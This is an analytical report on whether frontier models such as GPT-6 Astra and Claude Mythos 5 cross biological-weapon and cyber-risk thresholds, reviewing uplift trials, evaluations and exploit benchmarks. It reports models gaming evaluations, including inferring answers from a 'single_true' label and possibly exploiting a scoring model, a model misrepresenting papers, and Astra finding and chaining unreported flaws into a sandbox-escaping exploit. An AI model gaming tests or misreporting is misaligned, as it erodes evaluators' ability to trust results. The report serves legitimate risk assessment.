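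| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column. Because Astra may refuse questions it could answer correctly, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored.

The adjustment changes which side of the mark Astra falls on in only one test, the 60 tacit knowledge questions. Astra's score there rises from 63.3%, or 38 correct answers, to 90%, or 54, so refusals and evasive answers account for about 16. If those 16 are left out, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, which is still above the mark. On the other three tests, Astra falls on the same side of the mark however one treats refusals.

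Testing a helpful-only model would have shown more clearly what Astra knows. OpenAI used one in its tests of the expert threshold but published no helpful-only scores for these four tests. The adjustment also makes trends harder to interpret. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to the additional refusals rather than to greater ability.

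OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are saturated and may retire them. The tacit knowledge test is the clearer case, because Astra's adjusted score is about the same as earlier models' and there is little room for improvement above 90%. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may also be close to saturation, though this is less obvious from a score of 63.5%. A test can stop being useful well below full marks if the remaining questions are flawed or successive models all get stuck at the same level.

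SecureBio ran its own tests on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's classifiers switched off, and excluded refused questions from the scores instead of counting them as correct. Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT and 57.7% on a second version of it, the highest results SecureBio had seen. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts picked for their potential use as weapons, Astra scored 65.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 66.5%. On a third test, World Class Biology, Astra scored 61.6%, below its predecessor's 67.6%. The outside results confirm that Astra is better than most virologists at virology questions, but they don't show a large general improvement over the previous model.

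SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines results from several tests, has risen across successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more questions, but SecureBio finds that models are still improving on the questions they do answer.

All these marks come from experts, while the threshold concerns novices. The implied reasoning is that a novice with Astra has something like a good virologist to consult at any hour. For that to help, the novice has to describe the problem properly, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the right one. The test questions remove the first difficulty, because an expert has already written a clear description of what happened. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, is somewhat closer to ordinary laboratory work. It presents 100 tasks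 in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, but it still doesn't test the novice's part of the work.

### Novices at a computer

Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which used the five-fold threshold that Ho and Berg criticised, included novices. Participants had up to two days to write their plans. Those who had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the internet-only group's average. Anthropic had also decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

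The result was just inside the acceptable range, so Anthropic understandably didn't find it reassuring. Trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants, so one or two unusually good plans could have pushed the ratio past 2.8. It is also unclear how a plan's grade relates to its chance of working. In earlier trials at Anthropic, even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail.

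A larger study gave novices biology questions instead of a weapon to plan. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task, either with models or without them. The tasks came from eight sets of questions, including the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

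Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, though that comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models or ask colleagues. The gain over other novices is more convincing.

The models often did better alone than when novices were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. They may have asked poor questions or overruled good answers. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. The models were from 2025 and included o3 and Claude Opus 4, though only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

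This study shows that a model can give a novice answers that used to require an expert, but not whether the novice can use them in the lab.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government weapons laboratory. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model succeeded, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time.

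After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports that three people in the other group succeeded, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the results harder to interpret.

The researchers' observations may be more useful than their quantitative results. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away once the researchers switched to o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

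*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

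The participants then worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had to handle small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which resembles the process of building a virus from its genetic code. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

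Only nine of the 153 people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew the cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Grew the cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
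| Later statistical estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Some of the secondary results favoured the models. People with them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. They calculated the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the prespecified main result.

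Participants who had models thought less of the models' help by the eighth week than they had in the second. Over the same period, those without models became more convinced that models would have been useful. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### What a null result can and cannot show

The main result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not enable most novices to build a virus within eight weeks. If they could, many more than four of the 77 would have finished. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start of the trial, a month after Anthropic had released it with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The result therefore suggests that Opus 4 probably did not give this kind of novice much practical help in the laboratory.

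The trial can't rule out a smaller effect, even one that more than doubled a novice's chance of success, because the interval for the main result runs up to 2.62. Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling from 6.6% would still leave most people failing, but it could matter a great deal if thousands tried.

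The trial's conditions also differed from those an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide their activities. The organisers also simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. These conditions made success easier for both groups than it would be in reality. But the rules also prevented participants from taking longer than eight weeks, studying in the evenings or asking other people for help, all of which a determined person could do.

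The trial's participants also differed from the people the threshold describes. Anthropic's example of a novice is someone with an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject. Half of the participants came from biological subjects, but 18% studied humanities or something else outside science, and the organisers excluded anyone with much practical experience. A graduate who has spent a few terms in a teaching laboratory might get more from a model, because they are more likely to notice bad advice. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more than students, but the differences were too uncertain to confirm this.

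The trial's most serious limitation is the age of the models it tested. If they had helped novices a great deal, it would be reasonable to expect newer models to do so too, but their failure to help is weaker evidence that newer models would also fail. AI companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial alone, according to a post by one of its co-authors (METR, 2026).

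The trial was still worth doing. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted on average that 27% of people with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without, overestimating both the models and the novices. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. The trial also gives later trials a baseline for what novices can do with the internet alone, which had been a major point of disagreement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a five-fold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

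### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

Models beat experts on questions about laboratory work, but novices with models did little better in the laboratory than novices without them. The usual explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill. A novice can get instructions from a model for keeping cells free of contamination but still has to carry them out, and an experienced biologist can often see that a culture looks wrong without being able to explain why. YouTube's popularity in the trial fits this explanation, because a video can show a movement that is hard to put into words.

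SecureBio's staff think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They put learning to follow a procedure correctly and recognise common failures at weeks to months, and learning to work out an undocumented failure at years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which many students and amateurs already have. About 7,500 students, some of them still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems.

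The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the participants with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which Active Site had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But participants found even accurate pipetting difficult at first, and on the second day the organisers loosened the standard for moving on to the next tasks. A person can be unlikely to complete a series of tasks even when each one is within their ability. After weeks of unsupervised practice, many participants had learned a single technique, but very few had completed the sequence.

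Models may also be able to coach novices in some of these skills. A novice can photograph a dish of cells and ask what is wrong with it, and many VCT questions test this kind of diagnosis from images. In the trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture. METR cautions that nobody yet knows whether uploading pictures would have helped them, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more, did better at growing cells.

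Poor advice was also part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This task can be solved entirely on a computer, so it requires no hands-on skill.

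In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 56 assembled the DNA, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had the wrong pieces and four more had the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate in the lab was therefore 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

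If better advice had put all 60 people on the right track and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have assembled the DNA, instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it shows that models could produce noticeably more uplift without improving anyone's manual skills.

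Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly written questions much better. If so, the trial probably underestimates how much current models can help a novice. It is hard to tell from transcripts by how much, since a person who gets past the first mistake may fail at the next step.

Finding out would take a new trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still treated a study with more advanced models as future work. Finding people who can run such a trial seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies can do before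 each release.

### Have models crossed the novice threshold?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models without being able to rule out that the models had crossed the novice threshold. This is the weakest sense of "crossed", and the evidence easily supports it. Companies used to be able to rule out a crossing by showing that their models scored below experts on knowledge tests, but models now match or beat experts on most of these tests.

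Astra has also scored above OpenAI's marks on three of its four indicator tests. On the fourth, ProtocolQA, it scores below the mark even when every refusal is counted in its favour. That result is a reason to doubt that Astra is uniformly better than experts at troubleshooting, but it isn't enough to show that the model couldn't help a novice.

Anthropic has stated that Claude Mythos 5 meets the threshold. OpenAI is inconsistent about Astra. In one place in the system card, it says the model "reaches" the High level in biology, and in another it says it should treat the model as High as a precaution. The second description fits OpenAI's evidence better. OpenAI also says that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

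Nobody has publicly shown that models have this ability in practice. In the only large laboratory trial, novices with models completed the core sequence no more often than novices without them, and the Los Alamos study was too small to establish a difference. The case that current models meet the threshold therefore depends on the knowledge they contain and the improvement in their advice since 2025. This evidence is enough to justify safeguards and makes some practical uplift likely, but we can't tell from it whether a novice with one of today's models would succeed 7% of the time or 30%.

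## Replacing the rare expert needed for a novel biological weapon

A novice who wants to make a known weapon lacks skills that many thousands of biologists have. Somebody trying to invent a weapon has no procedure to follow, so they would have to choose among untried designs, predict which might work, and notice early when a line of research is going nowhere. Very few people can do that well. The expert threshold concerns whether a model could supply this judgement to a team that has no such person.

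Judgement of this kind is hard to test. Examiners can grade an answer about a failed experiment because somebody knows what went wrong, but the only sure way to grade a new design is to build it, which nobody should do with a weapon. Instead, Anthropic mainly has specialists grade research plans that people wrote with a model's help, and OpenAI mainly has models predict the results of harmless experiments that laboratories have run but not published.

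### Whose expertise the model replaces

Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that could help an expert or do the whole job without people.

The same model could meet one of these definitions and not the other. A powerful design tool that only a specialist could operate might reach OpenAI's level but not Anthropic's, since the team would still need its specialist. A model exactly as good as the specialist might cross Anthropic's threshold but add little to what the expert in OpenAI's definition could already do.

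Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold was closer to OpenAI's, because it required only significant help. *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives moderately resourced teams with expert backing as an example of who might receive it. Version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy changed the requirement from helping to substituting. Anthropic's list of changes says the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the same change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

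"Revises" is the more accurate word because Anthropic did not say in its May entry that the policy's substance was not significantly changed. It did say so in April, when it reworded its AI research threshold.

A model can meet the old wording but not the new one if it makes a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed without making any of them dispensable. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which fits this description. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not cross the new threshold, but that it could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems to qualify as significant help.

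In Anthropic's defence, it explained its stricter reading in April, before testing on Mythos 5 had finished. But anyone who reads "not crossed" with the old wording in mind will be more reassured than the new wording justifies.

### Plans graded by experts

In April 2026, Mythos Preview showed the same pattern as Anthropic's later exercises. People used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, reports that graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. But on a test of designing RNA sequences, the model's average performance beat at least three quarters of the human participants.

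Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given the RNA test to 57 people who were among the strongest in the American job market for machine learning in biology. They receive sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, and have two to three hours to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. In one of its eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 predicted the scores better than any person had. Anthropic considers this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing novel sequences. The rest of Anthropic's evidence comes from people.

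The exercise that came closest to showing that a model had crossed this threshold used Mythos 5. Anthropic gave six pairs of experts 16 hours to produce a complete research strategy for protecting crops against an imaginary engineered strain of a fungus. Each pair consisted of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists.

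Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single evaluation, but it included only six pairs. If the model had made all the pairs equally good and luck alone decided the ranking, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result fits the model having erased the specialists' advantage, but it also fits the specialists keeping a modest advantage that bad luck hid. Every pair had the model, so the evaluation did not measure how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

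Anthropic ran the exercise again for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist pair outscored one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was in technical details. For example, they noticed a trade-off, which the model had not flagged, between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

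Exercises closer to weapons development produced weaker results. To test Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all five chose the same class of agent, and reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

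Anthropic also asks specialists in biology and chemical defence to work through scenarios with the model and rate it. On its scale for uplift, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet given any model a 4, the rating that most resembles the threshold.

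The specialists rated the scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5.1 as largely feasible. When some of Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar task, graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said that the model helped them sort good ideas from bad ones, but that they had to use their own expertise to get useful information out of it.

Mythos 5.1 tended to offer optimistic plans and reassure people about real obstacles, then back down as soon as somebody challenged it. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who didn't know the field caught these errors less often than those who did, and carried them forward. A team without a specialist wouldn't know what to challenge, which is probably the best reason to think that the model doesn't replace an expert.

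### Impossible without the model, but still not feasible

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations in November 2026. Its exercise for this model had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

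Both results can be true because the participants were talking about time, while the graders were judging whether the plans would work. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, or about 120 hours. Nearly anyone working without the model would therefore run out of time at 16 hours, whether or not the finished plan was sound. A model that reads papers and runs analyses quickly can produce a report that would otherwise take three weeks, even if the report's central idea is flawed.

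Saving time is also different from replacing an expert. A well-funded team can usually wait three weeks, but waiting won't give it a specialist's sense of which ideas are new and which details matter. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 poorly calibrated on both. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

The low feasibility scores aren't entirely reassuring, though. The highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts, and their plan didn't score above 3 on feasibility either. Since even specialists with a frontier model scored that badly, the difficulty of the task or the 16-hour limit may explain the low scores as much as any lack of expertise. Teams also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, which may have held some of them back. The 3 would be much easier to interpret if we also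 had a score for the same specialists working for several weeks without the model.

The 15 days is better compared with the estimate of 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The 40 to 95 days for Mythos 5 came from different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that the models got worse.

### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

OpenAI's evidence about the expert threshold is easier to score. OpenAI suspects that an expert's main obstacles include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens, and its four current tests all concern design. It ran all four on GPT-6 Astra and, for three, also published scores from a new helpful-only version. The table gives the better score where there are two.

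| What the model has to predict | Measure | Mark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, package their contents | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How single changes to SHP2, a human protein, affect its function | R² (1 is a perfect prediction) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well the entry proteins of three bat coronaviruses work with the matching receptors of 35 mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
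| Which mutations appear next as phages and plasmids (small pieces of DNA in bacteria) evolve together | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

In the AAV test, the model gets 5,000 sequences with known results and predicts how 1,100 others will perform. In the SHP2 test, it gets results for about half of 411 mutations and predicts the rest. The coronavirus data involve no new mutations and come from an academic laboratory that used particles unable to produce infectious offspring. For the evolution test, researchers sequenced a population every day for 30 days, and the model predicts what comes next from the data up to that point.

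Negative log-likelihood penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that happened. If OpenAI's figure is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the gap between 12.58 and 9.40 is large, because Astra typically gave the mutations that occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to reach the mark. On AAV, Astra is fairly close to the mark, though no closer than its predecessor.

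These marks reflect opinions about what score would be worrying, whereas those for the novice tests mostly came from scores that experts had achieved. OpenAI admits that it found the marks for the three newer tests difficult to set, and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also considered how well one can predict mutations just from where they have recurred in other samples. The AAV mark came from internal and external expert guidance.

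Whether a model passes can depend on where the company sets the mark. OpenAI and Anthropic both use an AAV test from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic sets its mark at the score of ESM-2, a freely available protein model used in a simple way, and Anthropic's recent models pass. ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra's 0.528 would easily pass by that standard. The scores aren't interchangeable, because the tests use different data and OpenAI gives its model labelled examples while Anthropic doesn't. But someone who saw only that Anthropic's models were above the mark and OpenAI's was below it could easily conclude that Anthropic's were much better at this.

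OpenAI dropped two older tests whose thresholds were based on a survey of 20 experts. In one, the model had to pick which of five similar protein designs binds to a target. The threshold was 30%, and Astra scored zero. The model wasn't supposed to know that exactly one design worked, but some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test environment containing "single_true". A model that knows this can get about a fifth of the questions right by guessing.

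In the other test, Astra designed DNA sequences that certain proteins should bind to strongly. It had to beat a free design program 90% of the time but did so 11% of the time. Another computer model scored the designs, so a high score might only have shown that Astra had learned to exploit that model's mistakes. The replacement tests are clearly better because they compare predictions with real laboratory measurements.

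Low scores on the new tests are decent evidence that Astra can't reliably design biological agents by prediction alone. SHP2 is a well-studied protein and the task is much narrower than inventing something new, so a model that struggles with it would probably struggle to design a new agent. But a competent team would use specialised biological software rather than rely on a general-purpose model's unaided predictions, and Astra has improved at building such software.

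SecureBio tested whether models could reproduce biological AI systems from published papers without human help. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio tried were also the first models in its tests to generate designable proteins within the time and computing limits. These results suggest that the flat AAV score understates how much more useful Astra is to someone doing biological design, though they don't show that any of the proteins would work in a laboratory.

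### The dispute over "not crossed"

No developer has announced that a model has crossed the expert threshold, but Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" and thought that substitution for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". Even a few areas are worrying, because a weapons team may be missing only one specialist. Whether the model can replace that person depends on which areas those are, and Anthropic has not published a list.

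Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold because its ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor. The model recombined published knowledge reliably but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It sometimes detected a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. The company also argued that getting the best out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of work. That is a good argument about novices, but it is weaker here because the threshold concerns well-resourced teams, which can hire people with those skills.

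The company acted as if it might be wrong. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported only modest gains and found two further disqualifying weaknesses. The model occasionally misrepresented what papers had concluded, and its laboratory plans did not account for limits on space and staff. Anthropic then found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Because the weaknesses persisted across models, it is more believable that the threshold has not been crossed than any single exercise could make it. But the experts who tested Mythos 5.1 had mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects these faults were worse in that version. Anthropic said this modestly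 reduced its confidence.

The outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 still criticized how the company reached it. The human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also thought the RNA test gave the model too small a budget, which they estimated at a tenth to a half of the value of the human participants' time.

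A bigger budget would probably have raised the RNA score, but it probably wouldn't have changed the verdict. Mythos 5.1 already matched the best human participants, and Anthropic had decided that success on such tests wasn't enough. Anthropic had also run a version with 24 hours of tool use, twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and reports from earlier attempts.

The reviewers' complaint about independent checks is more serious. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no comparable check for biology and chemistry. When a decision depends on how a few people rate a model's judgement, someone outside the company should at least see their notes. The reviewers proposed giving an assessor all the non-public data behind the decision and the chance to ask follow-up questions.

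Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold, but he worries about later models. He expects somebody will eventually find a way around the failures that hold these models back, and he isn't convinced Anthropic's method will catch this in advance. Each model is a little better than the last, so each decision looks easy.

Steady improvement on the individual steps of a research programme can look like almost no progress on the whole for several model generations, then produce a large jump. Suppose a programme involves ten decisions, a mistake on any of them would make it fail, and a model gets each one right 70% of the time (the numbers are invented). The model would get all ten right about 3% of the time. At 85% per decision that rises to 20%, and at 95% to 60%. Better prompting and software might be enough to cause the jump without a new model. Anthropic found that they reduced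 some of Mythos 5.1's faults, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort.

### What would count as crossing

Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. OpenAI has published numbers, but even passing all four of its design tests wouldn't establish whether a model could replace the expert, because the tests don't cover coming up with creative ideas, which OpenAI considers an obstacle.

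For Anthropic's definition, the natural measure is how much of the gap between generalists and specialists a model closes:

(*M* − *G*) ÷ (*S* − *G*)

Here *S* is the average score of specialists without the model, *G* is the average score of generalists without it, and *M* is the average score of generalists with it. A result of 0 means the model didn't help, and 1 means generalists with the model scored as well as specialists. If specialists scored 7, generalists 3, and generalists with the model 6, the model would have closed three quarters of the gap.

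Anthropic's exercises with the crop fungus provide *M* but not the other two numbers. The Mythos 5 result suggests that *M* was at least as high as *S* on that task, provided that the model didn't make the specialists worse. *G* is the bigger gap in the evidence, because if the microbiologists could have written equally good strategies on their own in three months, the model saved them a great deal of time but didn't replace anyone.

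A ratio near 1 would also mean little if even the specialists' plans were unworkable. Evidence that a model had crossed the threshold would be convincing if generalist teams using it matched unaided specialists in several fields, on problems that generalists can't solve alone even with plenty of time. Graders would also have to expect the teams' plans to work, and the model would have to catch serious errors that its users missed.

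A laboratory should then test some of those plans. Anthropic said that it couldn't test the designs from its Mythos 5 evaluations experimentally, and that this further limited what it could conclude. That limit will always apply to weapons, but it needn't apply to harmless problems of similar difficulty. Many phages are safe to grow, so a laboratory could test whether a generalist team's phage design works as well as a specialist's.

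## Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human guidance

Testers can check whether a model can break into a computer by running the real software on an isolated machine and letting the model attack it. The evidence in cybersecurity is therefore more direct than in biology, and it has led to the most serious declaration so far, OpenAI's finding that Astra has reached Critical, the highest level in its framework.

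OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. OpenAI kept its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High until the summer. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical level, and two days later it released the model with a *Safety overview* (2026) that repeated the finding.

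After the August announcement, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, encrypted weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and alert people who can stop a task. Astra-based models also had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could widely use them as coding agents. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

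OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared that Astra met the threshold, though it still held back some smaller experiments. It therefore seems to have stopped more work because of its weaker statement, "cannot rule out", than because of the stronger one. When Astra went on sale, OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* had reported it would.

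A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. ("Hardened" systems have added protections that make them more difficult to attack.) OpenAI paraphrases the first criterion when it writes in its public summary that Astra can do this "across many well-protected systems".

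### Unknown flaws and working exploits

Astra's best-known result is a perfect score on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and its repair, and must write a working exploit for it. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

This is less impressive than it sounds. The test gives the model the flaw, so it measures exploitation but not discovery. It also gives full credit if one of five attempts takes control of the program. A model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts on every flaw would have a 99% chance of exploiting any given flaw at least once in five attempts, and about a two-in-three chance of exploiting all 41 flaws for a perfect score.

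OpenAI also suspects that Astra may have learned about some of these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the target flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one. Recalling published flaws is useful to an attacker because many people don't update their machines, but it won't work against software whose maintainers have fixed every publicly known flaw.

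OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Without being asked to, it also found two flaws that the maintainers did not know about and used them in its exploits. These two discoveries are better evidence for the Critical level than the perfect score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws.

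Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, measures more systematically how well models find flaws. A sandbox is a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of a computer, and AI companies use sandboxes to contain the models they test. The 22 challenges use software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra completed 10 challenges and Sol completed one. OpenAI notes that its real systems have further layers of protection behind this software.

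Together, these tests leave little doubt that Astra meets the first two parts of the definition, because it can find unreported flaws and turn them into working exploits. Its 12 failures on Sandbox Bench show that it can't do so every time.

### A browser and an operating system

Security researchers who use AI usually steer it by pointing it at a promising part of the program, sharing what they know and redirecting it when it gets stuck. To test what Astra could do without this help, OpenAI had its own experts supervise several long trials on real software. The experts were allowed to intervene for safety and check the results, but not to offer knowledge or ideas.

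Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself, called subagents, to work on parts of a problem in parallel.

In the browser trial, Astra found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours.

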